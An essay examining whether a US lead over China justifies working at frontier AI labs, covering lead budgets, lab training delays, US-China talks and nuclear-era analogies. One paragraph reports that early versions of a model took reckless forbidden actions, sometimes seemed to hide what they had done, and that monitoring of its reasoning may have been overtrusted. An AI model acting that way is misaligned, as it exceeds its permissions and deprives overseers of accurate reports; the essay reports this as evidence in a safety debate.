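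The clearest example so far came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pretraining would not begin until at least January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei said no particular incident had caused. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

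| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Public release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview | Nine weeks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

A six-week delay uses between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. The upper end is similar to Amodei's 2025 example, in which he imagined using a quarter of a two-year lead. But if an American competitor is three months behind Anthropic, six weeks is almost half of that lead, which is why Amodei called the delay very substantial.

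This is evidence that a leading company will slow down by choice. It is weaker evidence that a longer lead would make a company slow down more, since Anthropic did this while its American competitors were close. Aschenbrenner might answer that companies will be much less willing to stop once the intelligence explosion begins. That is possible, and nobody will know until then. So far, both companies have slowed down for weeks at a time in a tight race, and no company has been far enough ahead of its nearest competitor to show what it would do with a long lead.

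Amodei still rejects a complete pause, Ortutay reported, but he wants the industry to slow down. He also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach dangerous levels of ability without better safety and security. Such a rule would also apply to the nearest competitor.

### Racing to get the lead

A lead may reduce safety overall if a company gets it by hurrying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time for alignment work, and the effect on safety depends on what happens after the rush.

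Suppose an American company working at its normal speed could build powerful AI in 36 months, and its rival could do so in 42. If the company races, it could build it in 24.

| What happens | Company is ready | Rival is ready | Longest pause that keeps the company first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | Month 36 | Month 42 | Just under 6 months |
| Only the company races | Month 24 | Month 42 | Just under 18 months |
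| The rival races too | Month 24 | Month 30 | Just under 6 months |

If only the company races, it can stop for a year and still finish in month 36, six months ahead of the rival. It loses no time overall and does a year of safety work with much more advanced models. If the rival responds by racing too, the lead doesn't grow, and everyone loses 12 months. The company also loses those 12 months if it gains the longer lead but never stops.

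Export controls avoid this problem, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, and this is the best argument for his version of the strategy over a plain sprint. But that argument doesn't support taking a job making the models more capable, since that work contributes to the sprint.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments shouldn't give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. The measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that permanently gave up its safety rules would gain only a brief advantage. Abiri adds that good regulation often doesn't slow companies down, because clear rules reduce uncertainty.

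A percentage gap is a poor measure of a lead, the 2% figure is now old, and chip controls may make the next lead last longer than the last one. But leads can still disappear, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build one up now and use it later. Aschenbrenner himself observes that OpenAI looked far ahead of Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Google was a strong competitor again a year and a half later. If a lead is going to disappear anyway, the leader should use it early.

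If Abiri's claim about regulation is true, it would also matter in the Armstrong model, because a follower gains less by skipping precautions that take less time. The leader can then be safer with the same lead. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing research towards kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. A government that doesn't know whether its lead is four months or twelve will find it hard to delay development by six months to work on safety.

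They also warn that the winner could lose control of its own system. Coming first only determines whose precautions matter, so a company that wins in the Armstrong race model with a safety level of 0.2 still has a four in five chance of causing a disaster.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

The strongest reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so the time just before powerful AI arrives is worth much more than earlier time. On this view, they could learn more from a year of work with nearly superhuman models than from three years with today's, and a company would gain by hurrying to build such models if it then stopped.

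Mythos Preview provides some evidence for this. Anthropic describes it as its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure, but reports that early versions sometimes took reckless actions that were clearly forbidden. In a few rarer cases, its models seemed to hide what they had done. Late in the evaluation, the company found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate its models' abilities and to trust its monitoring of their written reasoning too much. Some problems in its safety process became apparent only after staff had started using the model.

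Researchers could not have learned all of this from a much weaker model. But when they found some of these problems, staff were already using the model widely, after a check that lasted only 24 hours. The discoveries would be a better argument for hurrying if Anthropic had stopped to deal with the problems before developing anything stronger. In April it warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems, but it kept building the next generation.

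A company can also need advanced models for safety research without needing to be first. A company three months behind can study similar behaviour three months later, and outside researchers can study it sooner if the leader gives them access. Being first matters most when the leader's own model is the immediate danger, because only the company that has the model can fix it or refuse to use it.

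## What the argument requires of a recruit when the rival is far behind

Suppose a recruit joined an American AI company partly to help beat China. After she has worked there for two years, China turns out to be so far behind that the American companies could stop for as long as the necessary safety work takes without a Chinese developer overtaking them. Whether she now has to do anything differently depends on which of the three reasons for joining persuaded her.

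### What becomes of each reason

If she joined to stop the rival, her work mattered because it could affect who built powerful AI first, and it no longer can. If China is 18 months behind and her company finishes three months early, China loses by 21 months instead of 18. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue similarly that governments have no urgent need to race to AGI if other countries are not planning to build it rapidly. Wanting to stop China does not justify speeding up development, but it still justifies some work, such as protecting a model's weights, because a theft could bring China back into contention.

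If a recruit joined to gain time for safety, somebody now has to use that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model from Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range is the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe only while the range stays above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, other AI research raises the frontier, and tests help the developer see where both are. Testing is of little use unless the developer stops or slows down when tests show that the frontier is about to pass the range.

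Speed also affects how much researchers can learn from each model. If development went at half the speed, they would have twice as long to study each generation before the next one replaced it.

Some of the time a lead provides has to go to people outside the laboratory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that several of the worst risks need political answers, such as an agreement that gives the loser of a race no reason to start a war. Legislatures and treaty negotiators can't work much faster just because a new model has come out. They also need to know what is going on, but racing companies have good reason to keep secrets. So a company could use part of its lead well by publishing what it knows and giving Congress time to act.

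A recruit who joined to have influence from inside still has that reason when China is far behind, because it never depended on a rival. While China was close, she could also tell herself that she was helping to beat it, even if nobody took her advice. Now her influence has to justify the job by itself, so it has to have changed what the company does, not just got her invited to important meetings. For example, her team's findings might have delayed a release, or the company might have adopted a safeguard that it would otherwise have skipped.

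Alignment research can take years to produce results, so it would be unfair to demand them every few months. Some insiders will also say they are saving their influence for one decisive moment. They may be right, but nobody can check this in advance. The best available indication is how the company responds to their advice on smaller matters.

China being far behind doesn't affect the company version of the argument, in which the rivals are other American companies. A recruit still has a reason to help her employer stay in front if the nearest rival is three months behind and much more careless, but if it is about as careful, it hardly matters to her which of them wins. Either way, a law or joint pause covering all the American companies is easier to defend when China is far behind.

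### Four possible duties

A recruit thinks that hurrying frontier AI work does harm, so the recruit has to slow down if the rival is far behind and the reason for hurrying disappears. If hurrying were harmless, losing the reason for it wouldn't require slowing down.

| Possible duty | Does it follow from the argument? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop adding to speed | Yes | Only the fear of AI that the recruit already has |
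| Press the employer to slow down | Yes, if she joined to gain time for safety | For others, a duty to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it |
| Say publicly that the premise has changed | No | A duty to correct or inform people |
| Leave | No | Evidence that staying does more harm than good, or a principle against taking part |

The recruit already believed that faster AI development was dangerous, and China was her reason for contributing to it anyway. If China is far behind, she loses that reason and should stop speeding up development. The only moral premise she needs is that nobody should add to a grave danger without a good reason, and she accepted that when she looked for a reason to join. She might find another reason, such as curing diseases sooner, but she would have to argue for it separately.

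She can often meet this duty without resigning, for example by moving from a team that makes the next model more capable to one that protects or monitors it. The line between the two kinds of work is blurred, as Anthropic's automated safety researchers showed, so she will have to use her judgement.

A recruit who wanted a lead so that developers could be more careful should press her employer to slow down once it has that lead. How hard she should push is less clear. She risks little by raising the question in a meeting but could lose her job for organising a petition, and the democratic-lead argument does not settle how much she should sacrifice. A colleague who joined only to stop China never took on the aim of gaining time for safety work. He might stop adding to the speed himself, but he would need another moral premise before he had a duty to restrain his employer.

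If American competitors are close behind, the recruit should mainly ask her employer to support rules or a joint slowdown that would also bind those competitors. Even a sympathetic chief executive may resist. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls voluntary safety measures by companies a "no-brainer", but he wants governments to keep to limited rules until there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and China's lag is not such evidence.

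She could reply that it changes how much is lost by being cautious. Suppose a six-month delay would prevent a catastrophe if a certain danger is real and achieve nothing if it isn't. If the delay might give Beijing the lead, she would want strong evidence of the danger before asking for it. If the delay would only lose some revenue and postpone cures for some diseases, a smaller probability of danger would be enough. Amodei's demand for strong evidence therefore makes more sense when the rival is close than when it is far behind.

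If the recruit has used the argument in public, or persuaded friends to join because of China, ordinary honesty requires her to tell those people that the premise has changed and that she has changed her mind. If she never did, a duty to speak publicly would depend on the stronger principle that insiders should inform the public about important matters. Many people accept this principle, but it isn't part of the argument that brought her to the company.

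She wouldn't need to reveal any secrets, since government testers publish their own estimates of the gap. Her statement could matter because officials still speak as if the contest were close. In June 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A defender of the argument might worry that Washington would relax its chip controls if it heard that China was far behind. That risk is real and is a good reason to add that the controls are partly responsible for the gap, but it doesn't justify letting people go on believing something false.

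If the rival is far behind, the recruit loses her original reason for joining, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to leave. She might now be doing excellent safety work that her replacement would do badly. She should leave if she concludes that she does more harm than good even in the best job the company will give her. She should also leave if she believes that people shouldn't take part in a seriously harmful enterprise, whatever difference their departure makes. An accountant might resign from an arms factory on this principle, knowing she will be replaced within a week. The democratic-lead argument can't provide such a principle, because it rests entirely on the consequences of actions.

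### A lead budget

All of this assumes that China is far behind, so a recruit needs a way to tell whether a particular lead is long enough. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose China is 18 months behind. The leader keeps six of those months in reserve: three in case testers have overestimated the gap, and three for whatever China might gain by stealing secrets. That leaves

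18 − 6 = 12 months

The leader could stop completely for a year or work at half speed for two, since at half speed it would lose half a month of lead every month. Working at half speed would keep giving safety researchers newer models to study, but a complete stop would be easier for outsiders to check.

This calculation assumes that China would keep moving at its usual pace. Suppose instead that half of its progress comes from copying American models. If the Americans stop producing anything new to copy, China slows to half speed, and each month of the stop uses up only half a month of the lead:

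12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 months

In general,

longest stop = (lead − reserve) ÷ share of its progress the rival makes by itself

If only a third of China's progress came from copying, the answer would be 12 ÷ ⅔, or 18 months.

The two-year figure is probably too high, because China could keep learning from American models that were already available. If those models kept China at full speed for six months, it would close six months of the 12-month lead in that time. Closing the other six months at half speed would take a year, so the stop could last 18 months.

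Copying also reduces what the leader gains by hurrying. If the Americans double their speed, the half of China's progress that comes from copying doubles too, and China moves at 1.5 times its old pace. The Americans then gain half a month of lead every month, instead of the whole month they would gain on a rival that copied nothing. So the more China depends on copying, the less of its lead America loses by slowing down and the less it gains by racing.

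The actual gap is probably four to nine months. With the same reserve held back, a nine-month lead would leave three months for delay, or up to six if half of China's progress came from copying. A four-month lead would leave none. On these figures, China isn't far behind if the safety work takes a year, but a lead near nine months would be long enough for Anthropic's six-week delay.

The six-month reserve is the easiest number to dispute, because a cautious official could always ask for nine months, or fifteen. The leader could manage with a smaller reserve if it paused in stages. It could stop for two months, have testers measure the gap again, and then decide whether to extend the pause. If the first estimate was wrong, the leader would find out before it had used up its lead.

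### Five rivals

The same lead can mean very different things, depending on how fast the rival moves and what it wants. The table uses the same six-month reserve. The rival makes 1.5 months of progress each month in the second case and half a month in the third. In both cases, the rival keeps its pace if the leader stops.

| The rival | Longest stop | Does beating it justify speed? |
|---|---|---|
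| 3 months behind | None | Yes, if the rest of the argument holds |
| 24 months behind and closing | 12 months | Not now, but it might later |
| 24 months behind and falling back | 36 months | No |
| Not trying to be first | Depends how quickly it could start trying | No |
| 3 months behind, but able only to copy | No limit, if a tie is acceptable | No |

When the rival is three months behind, the leader can't stop alone without losing its lead, and the rival's position gives a recruit no new duty to slow down. She should still want an agreement very much, because only an agreement would let her side take more care without being overtaken.

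When the rival is 24 months behind and closing, the leader can give up 18 months of its lead. It loses 1.5 months of lead for each month it stops, so the stop can last 12 months. If the leader first continues at full speed for a year, its lead falls to 18 months and the longest possible stop falls to eight. A recruit should therefore press her employer about a stop soon. Her manager might say that a closing gap is a reason to go faster. Going faster would preserve the lead for longer, but this helps safety only if the company means to use the lead later, and tighter chip controls could also preserve it without anyone hurrying.

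If the rival is falling further behind, waiting makes the possible stop longer. After another year at full speed, the leader would be 30 months ahead and could stop for 48 months. The manager can therefore say every year that the next year would be a better time to stop. Judged only by the rival's position, that is true, but a company that follows this advice will never stop. The date should depend on how dangerous the models are becoming. In Carlsmith's terms, the company has to stop before its capability frontier passes its safety range, however far behind the rival is.

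The Chinese government might have good models, only three months behind, and still care mainly about better factories rather than being first. While that remained true, a recruit who wanted to stop it from winning would have nothing to stop. The recruit would still need to watch how much warning there would be if it changed its mind. If Beijing needed a year to gather enough chips for a serious attempt, and outsiders noticed after three months, America would have nine months to respond.

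A dictator who mainly wants to control people at home might not need to build advanced AI first. A democracy that builds it first prevents this use only if it then stops everyone else from building it too. That is a much more aggressive plan than building AI carefully, and many recruits would not have agreed to it.

A rival that can only copy is far behind in the sense that matters here, even though the gap is only three months. However long the leader stopped, the rival could at most catch up. That would matter to someone who wanted a lead in order to deter Beijing, but not to someone who only wanted to avoid losing.

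This case may even reverse the advice to recruits. The copier will have whatever the American companies learn to build within three months of their learning it. If a recruit's main aim is to keep powerful AI away from the Chinese government, she has a reason to slow down, because hurrying would help Beijing get it sooner.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders can say that the lead exists only because people keep working. Chinese engineers are still working, and if every worried American researcher relaxed on hearing that China was 18 months behind, the lead could be gone in 18 months, and the people left at the companies would be those who had never worried. Anthropic's *2028* makes the point more hopefully, saying that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

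This is a good reply to somebody who wants to stop forever. But a leader that is 18 months ahead and stops for 12 is still six months ahead when it resumes, which is enough if the reserve was estimated correctly. The reply is therefore compatible with a lead being large enough, and it gives people a reason to work hard enough to keep the part of the lead they need.

The argument also applies poorly to a single engineer, because she has to use the same estimate of her contribution when deciding whether to stay and when counting the harm. If her work is too small for her stopping to endanger the lead, it was also too small to justify joining for the sake of the lead. If it is large enough to protect the lead, it is also large enough to add noticeably to the danger.

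A more worrying reply is that a lead can disappear suddenly. A rival state might steal the leader's models, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn, or the US government might give away the advantage in chips. Someone who slows down because of an 18-month lead may find out too late that the lead is gone.

But if a theft would remove the whole lead, a longer lead would be no safer, because a thief who copies the best American model erases a three-year lead in models as easily as an 18-month one. Hurrying only gives the thief a more capable model to steal. The remedy is better security, and because that takes time, working on it is one of the best uses of a lead. A theft may also do less lasting damage than defenders fear, because the thief still needs chips to run many copies and develop the next model.

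Policy is a real danger too, though by Bessent's account it hasn't yet done much damage. On 20 November he said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few while trying to develop its own chips. He thought China's chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Training models faster gives a researcher little influence over chip licences.

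So this reply also allows that a lead could be sufficient, but defenders who use it should say what would make the lead secure. For example, they might require that a company be able to resist theft by a well-resourced state and that Congress write the chip controls into law. Until those conditions are met, they have a reason to improve security and lobby Congress, but hardly any reason to make models more capable.

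The most hopeful reply from the argument's supporters is that a large lead makes an agreement possible. A country can slow down alone only until its lead runs out, whereas an agreement could last for decades. China's leaders may prefer to take their chances in a race if they are level with America, but they may accept limits that bind both sides if they are losing badly. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. Bessent similarly said in May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

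On this view, a recruit's hard work today could lead to a treaty that lets everybody work more slowly. But defenders of the view have to say how large a lead the leading side needs before it offers a treaty, or it can keep waiting for better terms. Chinese leaders may also get tired of waiting and try something more dangerous.

### When no lead is ever large enough

Some supporters of an American victory talk as if no lead would ever be enough. In September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this means that even a tiny chance of a Chinese victory, which will always exist, outweighs anything America could gain by slowing down.

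Anthropic is more careful than Bessent, but its view of the competition still makes it hard to say when America would be safely ahead. It says there is no finish line, and it describes four fronts: having the most capable models, using AI at home, spreading it abroad, and staying politically stable while AI disrupts the economy. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, so even if America were three years ahead in models, an official could still worry about AI adoption in Chinese factories. Anthropic comes closer to naming a sufficient lead when it says that 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous", but it doesn't say that America could slow down once it got there.

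The democratic-lead argument assumes that being ahead lets our side build powerful AI more safely. This is true only if the leader will at some point slow down to take more care, so the premise fails if no lead would ever be large enough for that. A recruit who fears AI takeover agreed to help with a dangerous sprint because a careful period was supposed to follow, and without that period the sprint would continue indefinitely.

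China's position also stops mattering, because the recruit has to hurry either way, whether to stay ahead of a close rival or to keep a distant one far behind. Someone who believes this shouldn't tell her that she is needed because China is close, since they would want her just as much if it weren't.

A more respectable reason to think that no lead would be enough is that the safety work might take 20 years, as Tegmark's view suggests. In that case the argument was already wrong before the recruit joined, because she could not have helped to win a lead that long.

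A recruit can find out which view her employer holds by asking how many months ahead the company would have to be before it slowed down, who would measure the lead, and what the company would then do. Her managers might answer, "Eighteen months on the government's tests, with our weights safe from state hackers." That threshold might be wrong, but she could check whether the company had reached it. If they can't think of any lead that would be enough, she should stop counting time for safety among her reasons for working there.

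### What America has done with its lead

The US-China talks of September and November 2026 are a test of whether America is using its lead to seek an agreement, and they have produced modest results so far.

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The meeting produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still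 called the talks an "AI Dialogue".

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

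In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails. The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said both leaders had agreed that neither side should launch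 a major military operation without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

These steps could prevent a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may leave military commanders so little time to decide that a hotline between capitals becomes less useful. A rule that keeps people involved in major attacks would help if both armies followed it.

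But nothing announced in either month would reduce America's lead. The two countries could report incidents, compare testing methods and keep humans in charge of their missiles while every American company trained its next model at full speed. Washington has therefore used none of its lead budget. It also tightened restrictions on China's access to chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and AsiaOne reported that Bessent thought American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

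Trump has even treated America's lead as a reason to accept fewer limits on AI, the opposite of what Anthropic hopes a lead will do. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He might become more willing to accept limits if America were two years ahead, but he might also see even less need for them.

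The talks give defenders some support, since Beijing negotiated while it was behind. Bessent would say it negotiated because it was behind. But a country that is behind has its own reason to want rules, because they restrain the leader more than the follower. America probably led by less than a year when it got these agreements, so they don't show that it needs a much larger lead to get China to talk.

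Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A recruit who hopes the lead will produce an agreement should look for an American proposal to limit the pace of AI development, such as one under which both countries would stop training at a set level of ability until inspectors had checked their safeguards. If China refused, that would be evidence against the claim that a lead can bring about restraint. So far, the United States has not announced such a proposal.

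## Whether recruits hold to their conditions after joining

A recruit who says she works on frontier AI only because of China has put a condition on her work. To keep to that condition if China falls far behind, she has to notice, accept that it matters, and change what she does while her colleagues carry on. Twice in the twentieth century, people who dreaded nuclear war joined a nuclear build-up because they feared a rival that turned out not to be racing, and very few of them changed course when they found out.

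Belfield told both stories in *Are you really in a race?* as a warning to AI researchers, particularly those who know little history. He relied mainly on Richard Rhodes' history of the atomic bomb and Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND from the late 1950s.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American project. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year.

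Hitler decided against a bomb project in June 1942. His armaments minister and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German programme, also couldn't rule out that fission would set fire to the atmosphere. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, so they had no rival for the last three years of their work.

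The second mistake was about intercontinental missiles. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of them by 1960 or 1961. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked obsessively to prevent such an attack.

According to *The Nuclear Worrier*, a review of Ellsberg's book, an official estimate in June 1961 still said the Soviet Union had fifty missiles. In September Ellsberg learned that it had four, all at one test site. The United States had about forty. The Soviet Union could have built many more by then, so Ellsberg concluded that it had probably never planned to conquer the world as Hitler had.

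Better estimates were available. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the US Army and Navy had estimated "a few" missiles from the same scanty evidence, and that the Air Force considered this estimate almost treasonable. President Eisenhower didn't believe in the missile gap either, but Ellsberg's colleagues thought of him as an old man who played too much golf.

### What they did when they found out

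Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted to deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, describes how he lost that reason. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat also realised that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first.

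Even so, Rotblat stayed for most of the year. He later explained, in a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He asked to leave towards the end of 1944, when he learned that they had given up long before.

Before Rotblat could leave, the security service produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, and the chief of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. When he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Ellsberg attributed the secrecy to the authorities' fear that others would follow him.

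In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat wrote that these scientists were the minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

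Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test. Szilárd, who was still on the project, organised a petition that July asking for limits on the bomb's use, and 70 scientists signed it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept it from reaching President Truman. Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb either, so staying to argue achieved no more in 1945 than leaving did. But leaving freed Rotblat to work on medical physics and to campaign against nuclear weapons, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that campaigning.

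The missile build-up also continued after the gap disappeared. Arms Control Today (2018) puts the peak of the American nuclear stockpile at more than 31,000 weapons, in 1967. Ellsberg moved from RAND to the Defense Department, and later described his years on the missile gap as "working conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem".

Belfield added the hydrogen bomb as a further example in reply to a reader. Several leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, strongly opposed building it in 1949. The government overruled them, and they carried on working on the programme. Ellsberg knew of only one person who left, his own father, who designed factories and also kept his reason secret.

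### Was joining the mistake?

Some of Belfield's readers thought he was judging with hindsight. One argued that when a rival's plans are uncertain, people should weigh the possible outcomes, which in 1939 included a Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb. Belfield largely agreed, and his essay had already said that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to join, meaning given what they knew at the time. But he was struck that better information, when it came in 1944 and 1961, didn't stop either build-up.

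Given this concession, the main lesson is about staying rather than joining. Another reader made the same point, noting that many scientists had said they joined because of Germany, but almost none left when that reason disappeared. Belfield replied that a sprint is probably harder to stop than to avoid.

Another reader complained that Belfield had picked two cases that suited his argument and mentioned only briefly the times when people underestimated a rival. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after the war. Belfield accepted that two cases couldn't establish a general pattern, and said he had meant only to tell a cautionary tale. He suspected that overestimates were more common, partly because armed forces and their suppliers get more money when people are afraid, but he wanted someone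 to study the question.

The objection is a good one, because the missile gap doesn't show that China isn't racing. Belfield is also guessing about the damage when he suggests that the scientists may have brought the bomb forward by a decade and the missile experts may have brought the build-up forward by about five years. The stories are better evidence that people can keep doing dangerous work after losing their main reason for it. But there are only a few of them, and the strongest comes from a world war, when leaving was unusually hard.

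Belfield attributes the speed of the Soviet bomb project to massive espionage against the Manhattan Project, so a project that began as a defence against Hitler ended up helping Stalin. Recruits' work at a leading AI company could likewise help a rival that is far behind, which is another reason to protect the company's models from theft.

### Why a condition weakens

At Los Alamos, new reasons replaced the goal of beating Germany to the bomb. Once Germany was out of the race, scientists could tell themselves that they were ending the war with Japan, and Groves was already thinking about the Soviet Union. Some of these reasons may have been good, but a scientist who was already there never had to ask whether he would have left his university for them. A recruit can drift in the same way from wanting to beat China to wanting to beat OpenAI, as did the hypothetical researcher who agreed to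 shorten her safety tests.

People also find it hard to abandon work they have put years into. The curiosity that kept physicists at Los Alamos may have been partly this reluctance, though Rotblat didn't describe it that way. The evidence is better for whole programmes than for individuals. Belfield thinks the Soviet biological weapons programme was hard to stop because so many officials, soldiers and factories depended on it. Nobody seems to have measured how much sunk effort affects AI researchers.

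Loyalty was strong at RAND. Ellsberg wrote of a sense of brotherhood among colleagues who believed they were saving the world. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, and he and another young analyst didn't join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. Early on, a senior colleague told him he was "absolutely wrong", and he was delighted to find people who argued so frankly. But this frankness didn't correct their false belief in a missile gap, because everyone took the gap for granted. A recruit who trusts her company because its staff argue openly therefore has reason to check whether they also argue about their assumptions about China.

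Money may delay departures, but the evidence is thin. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, or become his to keep. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills writes that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited until their shares vested, but anyone who stays for years will have vested shares, whatever their motives. Money can't explain everything, since Ellsberg said he would gladly have worked at RAND for nothing.

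Relying on an employer for information did great harm in both historical cases. The Los Alamos scientists couldn't check on Germany themselves. The government classified the estimate of four Soviet missiles above Top Secret, while the interviewer in Truthdig's *Daniel Ellsberg* recalls that the public had heard of 40 to 60.

A recruit today is much better off, because government testers and independent researchers publish estimates of China's models and chips. But they can't test models that Chinese companies keep secret, and a recruit will hear about the rival mostly from her colleagues. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. That is one person's impression, but he had worked at both leading American companies.

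### Has anyone left because the race premise failed?

No researcher seems to have left a frontier AI company and said publicly that China was too far behind to justify the work. Coxon came closest in his resignation thread, where he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called it a hubristic gamble to accept that race and try to solve alignment in a hurry.

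This is an attack on the company version of the democratic-lead argument. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but he thought the world was not on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He left because he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners later.

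Other departures have had other causes:

- Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Lawson (2026), in *Former Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Race Could Become ‘Uncontrollable’*, reports that he thought companies were investing too little in safeguards and wanted to inform the public from outside.
- Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* adds that he favoured working with China on safety, and warned that zero-sum thinking would lead people to cut corners.
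- Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was fairly close to AGI but not ready to handle it.

All of them thought the race was dangerous, but that is different from finding out that the rival isn't in it.

This absence doesn't show that recruits break their conditions. China's best models are probably only four to nine months behind, so a reasonable condition for leaving may not have been met yet. Some recruits joined for reasons other than China, as Carlsmith's explanation suggests, and others may have left quietly. AI researchers also haven't had clear proof that their rival has stopped, as the Manhattan Project scientists did.

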